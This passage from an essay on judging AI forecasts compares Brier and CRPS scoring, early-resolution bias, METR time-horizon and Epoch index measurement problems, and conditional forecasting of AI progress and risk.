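|---|---|---|
| Community median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to forecasters with good records | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The reviewers treated the two scores as "roughly comparable" because the CRPS, once each question's range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the average of the Brier scores at every possible threshold. They concluded that forecasters had done considerably better on the numerical questions.

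That average includes many easy thresholds, however. If a question about a test score allows answers from 0% to 100% and the result is 40%, the CRPS gives forecasters credit for knowing that the score would be above 1% and below 99%. A yes-or-no question usually has a threshold that people disagree about. Even an uninformed forecaster therefore gets a lower CRPS than Brier score. Someone who spreads their probability evenly over the range gets

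CRPS = (*y*³ + (1 − *y*)³)/3,

where *y* is the position of the result in the range. This is 0.083 for a result in the middle and 0.333 for one at either end. If results are spread evenly, the average is 1/6, or about 0.167, which is close to the baseline in the table. The uninformed forecaster on yes-or-no questions gets 0.25.

Comparing each score with its own baseline doesn't solve the problem. The community median was 17% better than the baseline on yes-or-no questions and 44% better on numerical ones, but the second figure depends on the ranges that the question writers chose. Suppose someone forecasts that a model will score exactly 44%, and it scores 40%. The CRPS of a single-number forecast is the size of its error, here 4 points. If the question allows answers from 20% to 60%, the rescaled CRPS is 4/40 = 0.10, which is worse than the baseline of 0.083. If it allows answers from 0%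 to 80%, the rescaled CRPS is 4/80 = 0.05, and the same forecast is 40% better than the baseline.

The yes-or-no and numerical questions also covered different topics, ranging from AI capabilities to laws, funding and computer hardware. The review is good evidence that the numerical forecasts contained useful information, but it can't show which format works better.

The Brier score of 0.207 is hard to interpret even without the comparison. When a critic called its record on AI "near chance", Metaculus replied that a perfectly calibrated forecaster, one whose 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time, has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*) on a question with probability *p*. This is worse than 0.207 for any probability between 30% and 70%. In a simulation that assumed perfect calibration, the Metaculus community scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time.

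But a score of 0.207 doesn't require much knowledge of AI either. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve Yes. If the share was the same for the AI questions, someone who answered 30% every time would have scored 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Always answering 40% would have scored 0.22, so even a rough guess at the share would have come close. The weighted forecast's score of 0.182 is better evidence of skill.

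### The same outcome in two formats

A fair test of question formats must ask about the same outcomes in each format. The AI Impacts surveys did this with people, but nobody can score the answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) yet. Researchers have recently run tests that they can score, using AI models as the forecasters.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a computer game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. The software plays a game, and forecasters get a report on its state at turn 60. They answer questions about seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270. In one game, a civilisation called Komi had 19 cities at turn 60. The numerical question was how many it would have at turn 240, and the yes-or-no question was whether it would have more than 25.

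The models ranked differently in the two formats. Among nine models with complete results, GPT-5.1 had the best Brier score on the yes-or-no questions, and o3 had the best CRPS on the numerical ones. Scores worsened at longer horizons in both formats, but much more on the numerical questions. From the shortest horizon to the longest, the average Brier score rose from 0.205 to 0.264, while the average CRPS rose from 0.134 to 0.639, almost five times as high. A Brier score can't get much worse than 0.25 unless forecasters are confident and wrong, whereas the CRPS keeps rising as the forecast number gets further from the result.

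In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) compared the models' forecasting scores with their general capability, as measured by Epoch AI's capabilities index. More capable models forecast better on the yes-or-no questions (rank correlation 0.45) but worse on the numerical questions about turn 270 (correlation −0.42, 95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.02).

The format of the questions did not cause this reversal. Merrill and colleagues converted the numerical forecasts into the yes-or-no probabilities they implied and calculated Brier scores from those. More capable models again scored better, with a correlation of 0.50 on the four types of question where declines were common. Whether the same forecasts appeared to improve or worsen with capability therefore depended only on the scoring method.

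An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a civilisation has 100 gold coins and ends up with 150. One model gives a 90% chance of more than 100 coins and is certain that there will be fewer than 1,000. Another gives a 95% chance of more than 100 coins but also a 10% chance of more than 10,000. On a yes-or-no question with a threshold of 100, the second model gets the better Brier score, 0.0025 against 0.01. But at each threshold between 1,000 and 10,000, it gives at least a 10% chance of a higher total, though the actual total is 150. Before any rescaling, that range of thresholds adds at least 0.1² × 9,000 = 90 to the second model's CRPS and nothing to the first's.

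The more capable models made this kind of mistake when something had been growing faster and faster and then collapsed. They followed the growth more closely and raised their high-end forecasts too far. They made the same mistake with real data on measles, house prices and hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could end Brazil's hyperinflation, but still gave a median forecast about seven million times too high.

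This may matter less for forecasts of AI records, which can rise more slowly but can't fall. The closest match in the game is the number of technologies a civilisation has, which can't fall either. More capable models had slightly better CRPS values on that question, but the correlation of 0.22 was not statistically significant.

Another test compares deadline questions with questions about dates. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions for six AI models. One result concerned drugs that strengthen opioid painkillers in mice without worsening the painkillers' effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered No when asked whether a method would show this by December 2025, and November 2029 when asked for the month. The two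 answers were consistent with each other, but both were wrong because the result came out in December 2025.

Across all results published after their training data ended, the models answered about 45% to 53% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. Always answering No would have been right 57% of the time. Some questions described altered versions of a result, for which the right answer was No. The dates the models gave were typically too late, with median errors from 4 months for Meta's LLaMA 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues scored the two formats on different scales, so their results don't show which was more accurate. They could compare them by converting each predicted month into a yes or no for the deadline.

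The forecasts were late partly because of how the results were chosen. Every date question was about something that had happened by March 2026. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so no correct answer could be more than seven months after that. Even a forecaster with reasonable beliefs about the timing of scientific advances would seem to predict dates that were too late, because the set leaves out advances that took longer. This can't be the whole explanation, since LLaMA 3.3 and GPT-4o had very different errors even though their training data ended within two months of each other.

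### Questions that resolve early

The same bias affects deadline questions. A question about whether something will happen within ten years can resolve Yes on any day, but it can normally resolve No only after ten years. Anyone who reviews the resolved questions before then sees too many that resolved Yes.

Suppose 100 questions open on the same day with deadlines ten years away. Each event has a 50% chance of happening by the deadline, and the risk is constant over time. The chance that an event has happened after *t* years is

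1 − 0.5^(*t*/10).

After three years this is 1 − 0.5^0.3, or about 19%, so about 19 questions have resolved, all of them Yes. The table tracks the questions up to their deadline and gives the average Brier scores on resolved questions for three people who each give the same answer to every question.

| Years | Resolved Yes | Resolved No | Always 20% | Always 50% | Always 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
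| 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 19 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 29 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

The person who always answers 50% gives the right probability for every question and has the best score in the end, but for nearly ten years the person who always answers 80% seems far better. If the questions were about AI, a reviewer after three years would conclude that progress had been much faster than sensible people expected, even though it had matched their expectations exactly.

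The direction of the bias depends on how the question is worded. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, which could resolve No at any time but could not resolve Yes until 2026. Similarly, a question about whether a benchmark will remain unsolved until 2030 can only resolve No early. Most deadline questions about AI are about whether something new will happen, so early results mostly favour people who expect fast progress.

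Date questions are affected too. If forecasters correctly give each of 100 events a median date ten years away, about 19 will have happened after three years, all at least seven years before their median dates. *AI Wins IOI Gold Medal* (qumeric, 2022) is a Metaculus question about the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It was due to close at the end of 2079 but resolved in February 2025. Reviews of AI forecasts can now count it, though they might have had to wait another half-century if AI had kept failing.

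The Olympiad question in the 2022 tournament also has this problem, because the year of AI's first gold medal could be known by 2025 only if AI had won one. The benchmark questions don't, because they were about scores on fixed dates and would have resolved whatever the scores were. This makes them better evidence that participants underestimated AI. Another tournament question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The superforecasters could turn out to be wrong at any time, but they can't be shown to be right until 2030.

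Early resolution also gives away answers when researchers test AI forecasters on past questions. They often use such questions, hiding any information from after a certain date, because this is much faster than waiting for new ones to resolve. Paleka and colleagues compare the model's position to being asked by a time traveller from 2035 whether humans will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no could not be known until 2040. One set they examined contained questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early.

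Those percentages are large enough that they could affect comparisons between models. If a model works out the answers to 10% of the questions and would otherwise have scored 0.25 on them, its average Brier score improves by 0.025, which is more than the 0.015 difference between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 in the tests by Bosse and colleagues. Paleka and colleagues have no proof that models exploit the clue, and if all models exploited it equally, their ranking would not change.

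Their remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. A reviewer of human forecasts can apply the same rule by waiting until each question's scheduled date to count it, even if the answer was known years earlier. In the example above, none of the 100 questions would count until the tenth year. The rule removes the bias but leaves very little evidence about long-range forecasts of AI, because most of their deadlines have not yet passed.

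A reviewer who can't wait for the deadlines can score every question at an interim date, including the ones still open. If 19 of 100 events have happened after three years, those count as Yes and the other 81 as No. This requires a forecast for year three, which can't be worked out from a ten-year probability alone. A forecaster who gives 50% for ten years might expect the same chance every year, which implies 19% by year three, or might expect nothing to happen before year eight. People who gave several dates or probabilities can be scored this way. Levermore did this with the AI Impacts milestones, judging all 32 at once whether or not they had happened.

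### How people choose the questions

Even a complete record reflects the choices of the people who wrote the questions. They usually want the answer to be uncertain, because nobody learns much from forecasts that are all close to 0% or 100%. Bosse and colleagues list a "non-extreme base rate" among the main qualities of a good question. For a benchmark score, question writers therefore tend to set the threshold near the middle of what people expect.

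Precise and vague forecasters with the same median are especially hard to tell apart when a question's threshold is near that median. If the threshold is exactly at the median, they all answer 50% and get a Brier score of 0.25, whatever happens.

Other choices of questions make forecasting look too easy. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution announces a plan, a question about whether it will carry out the plan within three months almost always resolves No. A set with many such questions rewards people who have learned to answer No. Their own set had 1,499 questions, written by AI models and checked by other AI models, and 29% resolved Yes. The models that forecast these questions gave average probabilities of 37% to 42%, so they overestimated how many events would happen. Participants in the 2022 tournament erred in the opposite direction by underestimating AI progress.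 Neither error can be treated as a general habit of forecasters without looking at what they were asked.

The mix of questions also affects which skills most improve a forecaster's average score. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set in which 50 questions have a 50% chance of resolving Yes and 50 have a 5% chance. Someone who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no special knowledge about the other questions scores 0.125. Someone who has no special knowledge about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the other questions scores about 0.10, which is better because lower scores are better. For AI, the rare events might include a sudden breakthrough or a serious accident, so the average score can favour the forecaster who is worse at predicting the events that matter most.

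The answers to AI questions also often depend on the same underlying cause. Suppose 20 questions will all resolve Yes if progress is fast this year and No if it is slow, and both are equally likely. An honest forecaster answers 50% on every question and scores 0.25, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. A gambler who answers 100% on every question scores either 0 or 1. The gambler's average score is 0.5, twice as bad as the honest forecaster's, but the gambler still wins half the time. If many gamblers answer 100% on every question and many others answer 0%, a gambler will always come first. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecasts for each. Over four periods with independent outcomes, the gambler would have only a 1 in 16 chance of a perfect record.

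## Asking for a number instead of a yes or no

We can't tell from the scores collected so far whether people forecast AI better when they give numbers or when they answer yes-or-no questions. A numerical question asks for the value of a quantity on a given date. The reason to use one is that the answer captures much more of what a forecaster believes. People usually answer with a quantile forecast, which lists the values they think the outcome has, for example, a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of falling below.

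### From quantiles to any threshold

The question writer chooses a metric, a date and the conditions of the test. For a time horizon, those conditions include the success rate, the tester and the number of tokens a model may use. Forecasters then give quantiles for the metric's value on that date. Anyone can draw a curve through these and read off the probability of passing any threshold.

Cotra's January forecast on Planned Obsolescence, for example, has a 20th percentile of about 15 hours, a median of 24 and an 80th percentile of about 40 for the record time horizon at the end of 2026. Suppose the uncertainty on each side of the median follows half a bell curve, measured in doublings. The 80th percentile of a bell curve is 0.84 standard deviations above the middle, and 40 hours is log₂(40/24) ≈ 0.74 doublings above 24. The standard deviation is then 0.74/0.84 ≈ 0.88 doublings on the upper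 side, and the same steps give 0.81 on the lower side. A threshold of 48 hours is one doubling above the median, or 1/0.88 ≈ 1.14 standard deviations, so the chance of passing it is 13%.

The last column of the table shows the calculation redone with a Cauchy distribution, which matches the same three quantiles but gives extreme results much more probability.

| Threshold | Chance of passing, bell curve | Chance of passing, Cauchy |
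|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 89% | 85% |
| 20 hours | 63% | 66% |
| 30 hours | 36% | 33% |
| 48 hours | 13% | 16% |
| 100 hours | 0.9% | 8% |

One forecast answers all five deadline questions, and readers can apply it to a sixth threshold without going back to the forecaster. However, the answers are only reliable near the stated quantiles. The choice of curve hardly affects the answer at 30 hours but changes it about ninefold at 100 hours. This turned out to be important because by March Cotra was guessing more than 100 hours, a range the three quantiles left open. Asking for the 5th and 95th percentiles as well would have helped.

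How you combine several people's forecasts also affects the probabilities of extreme outcomes. The two forecasters from the earlier example have medians of 17.5 and 46 hours, each with a standard deviation of one doubling. Averaging their quantiles (in doublings) gives a 3.5% chance of passing 100 hours. Averaging their probabilities gives 7%, because it includes their disagreement in the uncertainty. The combined median is about 28 hours either way.

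### Three estimates of the doubling time

METR's time horizon is the best-known metric for such questions, and METR has twice changed its estimate of how fast it is growing. The original paper, from March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. By August 2025, growth appeared to be faster. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

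Most of the tasks behind the first estimate took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), so METR needed longer ones as models improved. In January 2026 it released a revised set, Time Horizon 1.1, with 31 tasks of at least eight hours, up from 14, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The new estimate of the doubling time, for models released since 2023, was 131 days, or about 4.3 months. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the estimate fell to about 3.6 months.

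The last column of the table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 16 hours to 167 hours, which is roughly a month of full-time work.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | From 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 24 months |
| January 2026 | 4.3 months | 6.9 times | 15 months |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | 12 months |

The first estimate in the table covers models from 2019 on, while the second covers only those from 2023 on, and METR changed the tasks both times. The table alone is therefore not enough to conclude that progress became twice as fast between March 2025 and November 2026.

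Some critics doubt that the steady doubling means much. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) suspects that it follows almost automatically from METR's method. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, so a model that solves one more task than its predecessor will nearly always land close to the trend. METR also tends to add models it expects to set records, and developers are trying to improve at tasks like METR's.

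This is partly right. METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours, and each further group of tasks that models solve corresponds to roughly one more doubling. Progress therefore shows up as doublings, rather than a steady gain in hours, largely because of how METR chose its tasks. But the method doesn't make models solve new tasks at a steady pace. If they had solved half as many new tasks each month in 2025 as in 2024, the doubling time would have become longer, but it became shorter.

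### The top of the test

A test is saturated when a model solves nearly everything in it. A saturated test can't measure how capable the model is. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. The confidence interval spans 2.7 doublings, which is about ten months of progress at the November pace or nineteen months at the original pace.

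Running the same tasks more often would hardly narrow the uncertainty. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if repeated attempts were independent, an AI would get the same result on every attempt at about 60% of the tasks, but the actual figure was 83%. A model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so METR needs more tasks. There are only five at the top, so each one accounts for 20 percentage points of the success rate there.

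METR had trouble measuring models even before Mythos. It has to bracket a model's ability between tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had no firm upper limit on its ability. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. In its report for December to February, METR described the expanded set as nearly saturated, though the set had come out only in January.

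Saturation can turn a numerical question back into a deadline question. If METR can report only that the record is above 16 hours, a scorer can check the probability a forecaster gave to passing 16 hours, but not how the forecaster spread that probability over higher values. On the bell curve above, Cotra's probability of passing 16 hours was 77%.

### Robust trends and uncertain levels

A single model's horizon also depends a good deal on choices in the analysis. In a March 2026 note, METR (2026) tried several reasonable alternatives to the standard method, mostly on Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes under that method. Some of the effects below are for Opus 4.6 and others are for the best recent models as a group.

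| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only the tasks METR keeps private | 40% lower (7 h 11 min) |
| Fit other curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| Pretend the model solved every task under 15 minutes | 25% lower (9 hours) |
| Count tasks over 8 hours as 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower |

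In the fourth row, the 50% horizon gets shorter even though the results are better. The logistic curve for a strong model predicts success on practically every short task, so a few failures on easy tasks make the whole curve shallower, and it falls to 50% only at longer task lengths. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length, while the 80% horizon nearly doubles to more than two hours.

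A deadline question with a threshold of 10 hours would resolve Yes for Opus 4.6 on the full set of tasks and No on the private ones. Most of the difference between the two results came from a few public machine-learning problems on which the model did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Asking for a number doesn't remove this kind of error, but a change from 12 hours to 7 lowers a good forecaster's score much less than a change from Yes to No.

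The 80% horizon is even less certain. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves could double the estimate for recent models. But Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's figures are about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Yet Moss finds that a tenfold error would move forecast dates by no more than about a year. The arithmetic supports this for a fast trend. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in 3.3 doublings, or 12 months.

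An error that affects every model by the same factor raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's working times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely change the doubling time. METR (2026) had made a similar point in January about its earliest data. Whether OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds makes little difference to the trend.

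Recent acceleration is harder to establish than the long-run trend, because many of the longest tasks have only estimated human times. The longest task in METR's original paper was about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a range of about 13 doublings. If the longest tasks take people twice as long as METR thinks, the long-run trend is missing about one doubling in 13. But from o3 in April 2025 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon grew by only about three doublings, so an error of one doubling would be a third of the measured growth. ErnestScribbler raises a related problem. If METR's stronger testers attempted the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the true doubling time could be different. This can't be resolved with the public data.

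### Many benchmarks on one scale

Since every test eventually saturates, Epoch AI combines many of them in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from item-response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which reflects how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is

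score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best reproduce all the published scores together.

Two models can be compared without being tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 88% on it. On a hard benchmark, B scores 50% and model C scores 88%. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 88% corresponds to 2 units, so B is 2 units above A and C is 2 units above B. That puts C 4 units above A, and the formula predicts that C would score 98% on the easy benchmark. Real data are much messier, and the slopes also have to be estimated, which requires results from several models on each benchmark.

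On a given benchmark, each additional point on the index multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, where the odds are the score divided by its distance from 100%. If the benchmark has a slope of 0.1 per point, a gain of 10 points multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. This raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 90% only to 96%. The index's zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 50% more capable than one at 100. GPT-5 had an index of 2.7 on the original scale and 150 on a later one.

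People often convert points into time. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noted gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points on a graph of Anthropic's models, between pairs that were probably earlier and later versions of the same model. On a trend of 29 points a year, such a gap equals about three weeks of progress. If the trend were half as steep, it would equal about six weeks, so the conversion needs a date and a trend as well as the number of points.

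The index has no ceiling of its own, because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as old ones saturate. But as Nguyen and Fithian point out, its units are harder to understand than hours of human work. The index also depends on which benchmarks people create. If most new ones test mathematics and programming, and developers train their models mainly on those subjects, the index can rise faster even though progress at other kinds of work does not speed up.

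### Can a scale show how much better a model is?

A more basic objection to all of these numbers is that test results only rank models. If one model scores 60% and another 40%, the first is probably better at the subject, but not necessarily 50% better. The next 20 points might be much easier or much harder to gain than the last 20. Stretching the scale in one place and squeezing it in another would keep the models in the same order, but it could make a steady trend look like an acceleration or a slowdown.

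Time horizons don't fully avoid the problem, even though an hour is a real unit. The step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 raised the horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes, a gain of 2 hours 32 minutes. Measured in hours, that step was larger than all previous progress in AI, which is hard to believe. The same step was 1.1 doublings, compared with at least 11 between GPT-2 and GPT-5. Doublings fit most people's impression of AI progress better, though that impression isn't a measurement.

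Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis gives the objection some statistical support. The time a task takes a human predicts its difficulty for an AI well across METR's tasks as a whole, but difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so multiplying the time by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Beyond the longest tasks METR has now, there could be another range where difficulty barely rises, or one where it rises unusually fast. Going from 16 to 160 hours might therefore be much easier, or much harder, than going from 1.6 to 16.

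They also found a partial answer in their model's direct estimates of each AI's ability, made before converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched the logarithm of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's graph may therefore be a good record of a general ability at software tasks, with labels in hours that are somewhat misleading in one range. A one-unit gain on this ability scale multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, so its steps are equal in at least one clear sense. But it isn't a scale of general capability, because being good at METR's tasks is not the same as being good at a job.

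A quantile forecast depends only on the order of the possible outcomes. If the median is 24 hours, then the median in doublings is log₂ 24, and it converts the same way under any other rescaling that preserves the order. The same is true of every other quantile and of the probability of passing a threshold. Averages, however, depend on the scale. If 10 hours and 90 hours are equally likely, the average is 50 hours on the ordinary scale, but 30 hours if the forecaster averages doublings and converts back to hours. The CRPS also changes with the scale, so the question writer has to choose a scale before the outcome is known.

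The objection is much stronger against claims about speed, such as those in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement), Anthropic has progressed about twice as fast on the ECI since October 2025 as it did before. That rate is measured in points per year, so it means capability is growing twice as fast only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much added capability as a point lower down.

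The trend also depends on how the analyst draws it. dprkay thought the same graph fitted quite well with a one-time jump when Anthropic moved to its larger Mythos models and a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had rejected a jump alone as the explanation, and under dprkay's version progress still sped up, though by less than a factor of two. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to decide between the two readings.

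Some comparisons of speed avoid the problem of scale. The answer to "How many months after the best American model will a Chinese model reach the same score?" depends only on dates and on which score is higher, so it is the same whether scores are measured in hours, doublings or index points.

### Writing a question that outlasts its test

Asking for a number fixes two problems with deadline questions. The answer no longer depends on which threshold the question writer picked, and the forecast shows a median and a spread, which a single probability does not. But the answer still depends on how much effort goes into testing. A higher token limit can make a time horizon several times longer, as it did on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, so forecasters need to know which limit applies in either format.

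The choice of metric matters just as much. METR's January note reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. Naam found that horizons from benchmarks can be far longer than those in companies' own work. Someone who wants to know about office work should therefore ask for a success rate on office work, because even a precise forecast of the wrong number is not much use.

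Suppose forecasters must predict the longest 50% time horizon of any public model released by the end of 2027. The table lists some ways the test could fail to provide an answer, with a rule for handling each.

| What may happen | What the rules can say |
|---|---|
| METR is slow to test a new model | Count results published up to three months after the deadline |
| METR changes its tasks or its analysis | Ask for the ratio to a named older model, measured on the same version of the test |
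| METR reports only a lower limit | Record the result as "above" that limit, and score forecasts only on thresholds up to it |
| METR stops publishing horizons | Use a named substitute, such as the gap in ECI points between the best model and the older one |
| Scores depend on the token limit | Use METR's standard setting, and publish the limit with the result |

Dividing a model's horizon by an older model's removes much of the uncertainty about levels. For example, counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, or up to 0.56 doublings for a single model, but it would change the ratio between two models by a factor of at most 1.47/1.28 ≈ 1.15, or 0.2 doublings. METR also says that its error bars are somewhat smaller for comparisons between models than for single models. But some revisions don't cancel, because they affect some models more than others. In March 2026 METR corrected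 a statistical mistake that had made all its curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

The question writer can also check in advance whether the test has long enough tasks, by collecting a few trial forecasts and comparing their 95th percentile with the longest tasks. On the bell curve fitted to Cotra's January forecast, the 95th percentile is about 65 hours. Even after METR expanded its test that month, it had no task longer than 30 hours.

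## Conditional forecasts and sets of linked questions

A numerical forecast shows how unsure a forecaster is, but not why. Two people could give identical quantiles even if one doubts that any company will finish a much larger model in time, while the other expects the model but doubts that it will be much better. A conditional forecast, which is a forecast of one thing assuming that another happens, can separate these doubts.

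The probability of B given A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

If A happens, a platform scores the forecast of B in the usual way. If A doesn't happen, the forecast is void, so the platform ignores it, or a market returns the traders' money. Forecasters still do best by being honest. Let *p* be the probability of B given A that a forecaster believes, and *q* the one they state. If a void forecast counts as zero, the expected Brier score is

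P(A) × [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²],

which is lowest when *q* = *p*. The chance of A doesn't change the best answer, but it does change how often a good answer pays off. If A has a 5% chance, careful work goes unscored 19 times out of 20.

A platform can avoid void forecasts by asking for P(A and B) and P(A) separately and dividing the first by the second. Both questions always resolve, but when A is unlikely, a small error in either answer can greatly change the result. For example, answers of 3% and 5% give a conditional probability of 60%, but changing the 3% to 2% or 4% gives 40% or 80%.

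### Conditions and causes

A high probability of B given A doesn't show that A causes B. Suppose that research at a company has an even chance of going well or badly. If it goes well, the company has an 80% chance of paying for a very large training run, and its next model has a 70% chance of passing some threshold. If it goes badly, the chances are 20% and 30%. Suppose also that the size of the run makes no difference to the score. The chance of passing given a large run is still

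(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3) / 0.5 = 62%,

compared with 38% without one. A reader could easily conclude that the large run adds 24 percentage points, when it adds nothing. It is only a sign that the research went well.

The same caution applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports the ninth wave of its expert panel. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The panellists explained the difference causally, arguing that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. But a world with rapid progress might also have weaker regulation or more international rivalry, so we can't tell from the two medians how much of the difference comes from speed alone. The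 institute says only that the comparison partly identifies the added risk.

Testing budgets are easier to study because a tester can run the same model with a small budget and a large one. Both forecasts then resolve, and the difference between the model's two scores is due to the budget.

### Taking one probability apart

Suppose a deadline question is whether publicly available AIs will have solved, in official tests, at least a quarter of the 68 open mathematical problems in FrontierMath Erdős by the end of 2027. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them with a budget of $300 per problem. The probabilities below are made up.

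A forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that some company will train a model with ten times Astra's training computation in time, and an 80% chance that it will then release the model, so the chance of a release is 60%. The forecaster also thinks the testers are equally likely to keep the $300 budget or raise it to $3,000, whatever the companies do.

| Larger model released? | Budget per problem | Chance of this case | Chance of yes in this case |
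|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | $3,000 | 30% | 60% |
| Yes | $300 | 30% | 30% |
| No | $3,000 | 20% | 25% |
| No | $300 | 20% | 5% |

By the law of total probability, the answer to the deadline question is the average of the last column, weighted by the chance of each case:

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 33%.

A second forecaster is 90% sure of a release but expects less from the larger model, giving it a 50% chance with the large budget and 20% with the small one. The other two conditional probabilities match the first forecaster's. This forecaster also answers 33%, so the two seem to agree. If a company then releases the model, the first forecaster moves to 45% and the second only to 35%. If both had given conditional forecasts, readers could have seen the disagreement in advance and known what evidence could settle it.

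The table also shows how much of the uncertainty comes from the test. The first forecaster's answer is 20% if the resolution criteria fix the budget at $300 and 46% if they fix it at $3,000. The question writer can remove this uncertainty by adding one line to the rules, but the uncertainty about the release is unavoidable.

### Conditional trees for AI risk

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a report for the Forecasting Research Institute, is the largest attempt to use conditional forecasts to choose better questions about AI. A conditional tree starts from a distant "ultimate question" and works back to earlier events that would change someone's answer to it. The report's ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100.

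The team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability of extinction, then proposed warning signs that might appear by dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. Each sign had to be at least 10% likely, and interviewees said how much it would change their estimate. The team didn't ask them whether the sign would cause extinction. It then turned the signs into 75 questions with resolution criteria, which few of the experts had much practice writing.

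Eight superforecasters rated all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. After this filter, the team ran a slower survey of 13 questions, including two popular Metaculus questions for comparison. The team told the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each question. Eleven experts each answered three or six questions. The experts put the chance of extinction at 16.8% on average and the superforecasters at 0.25%.

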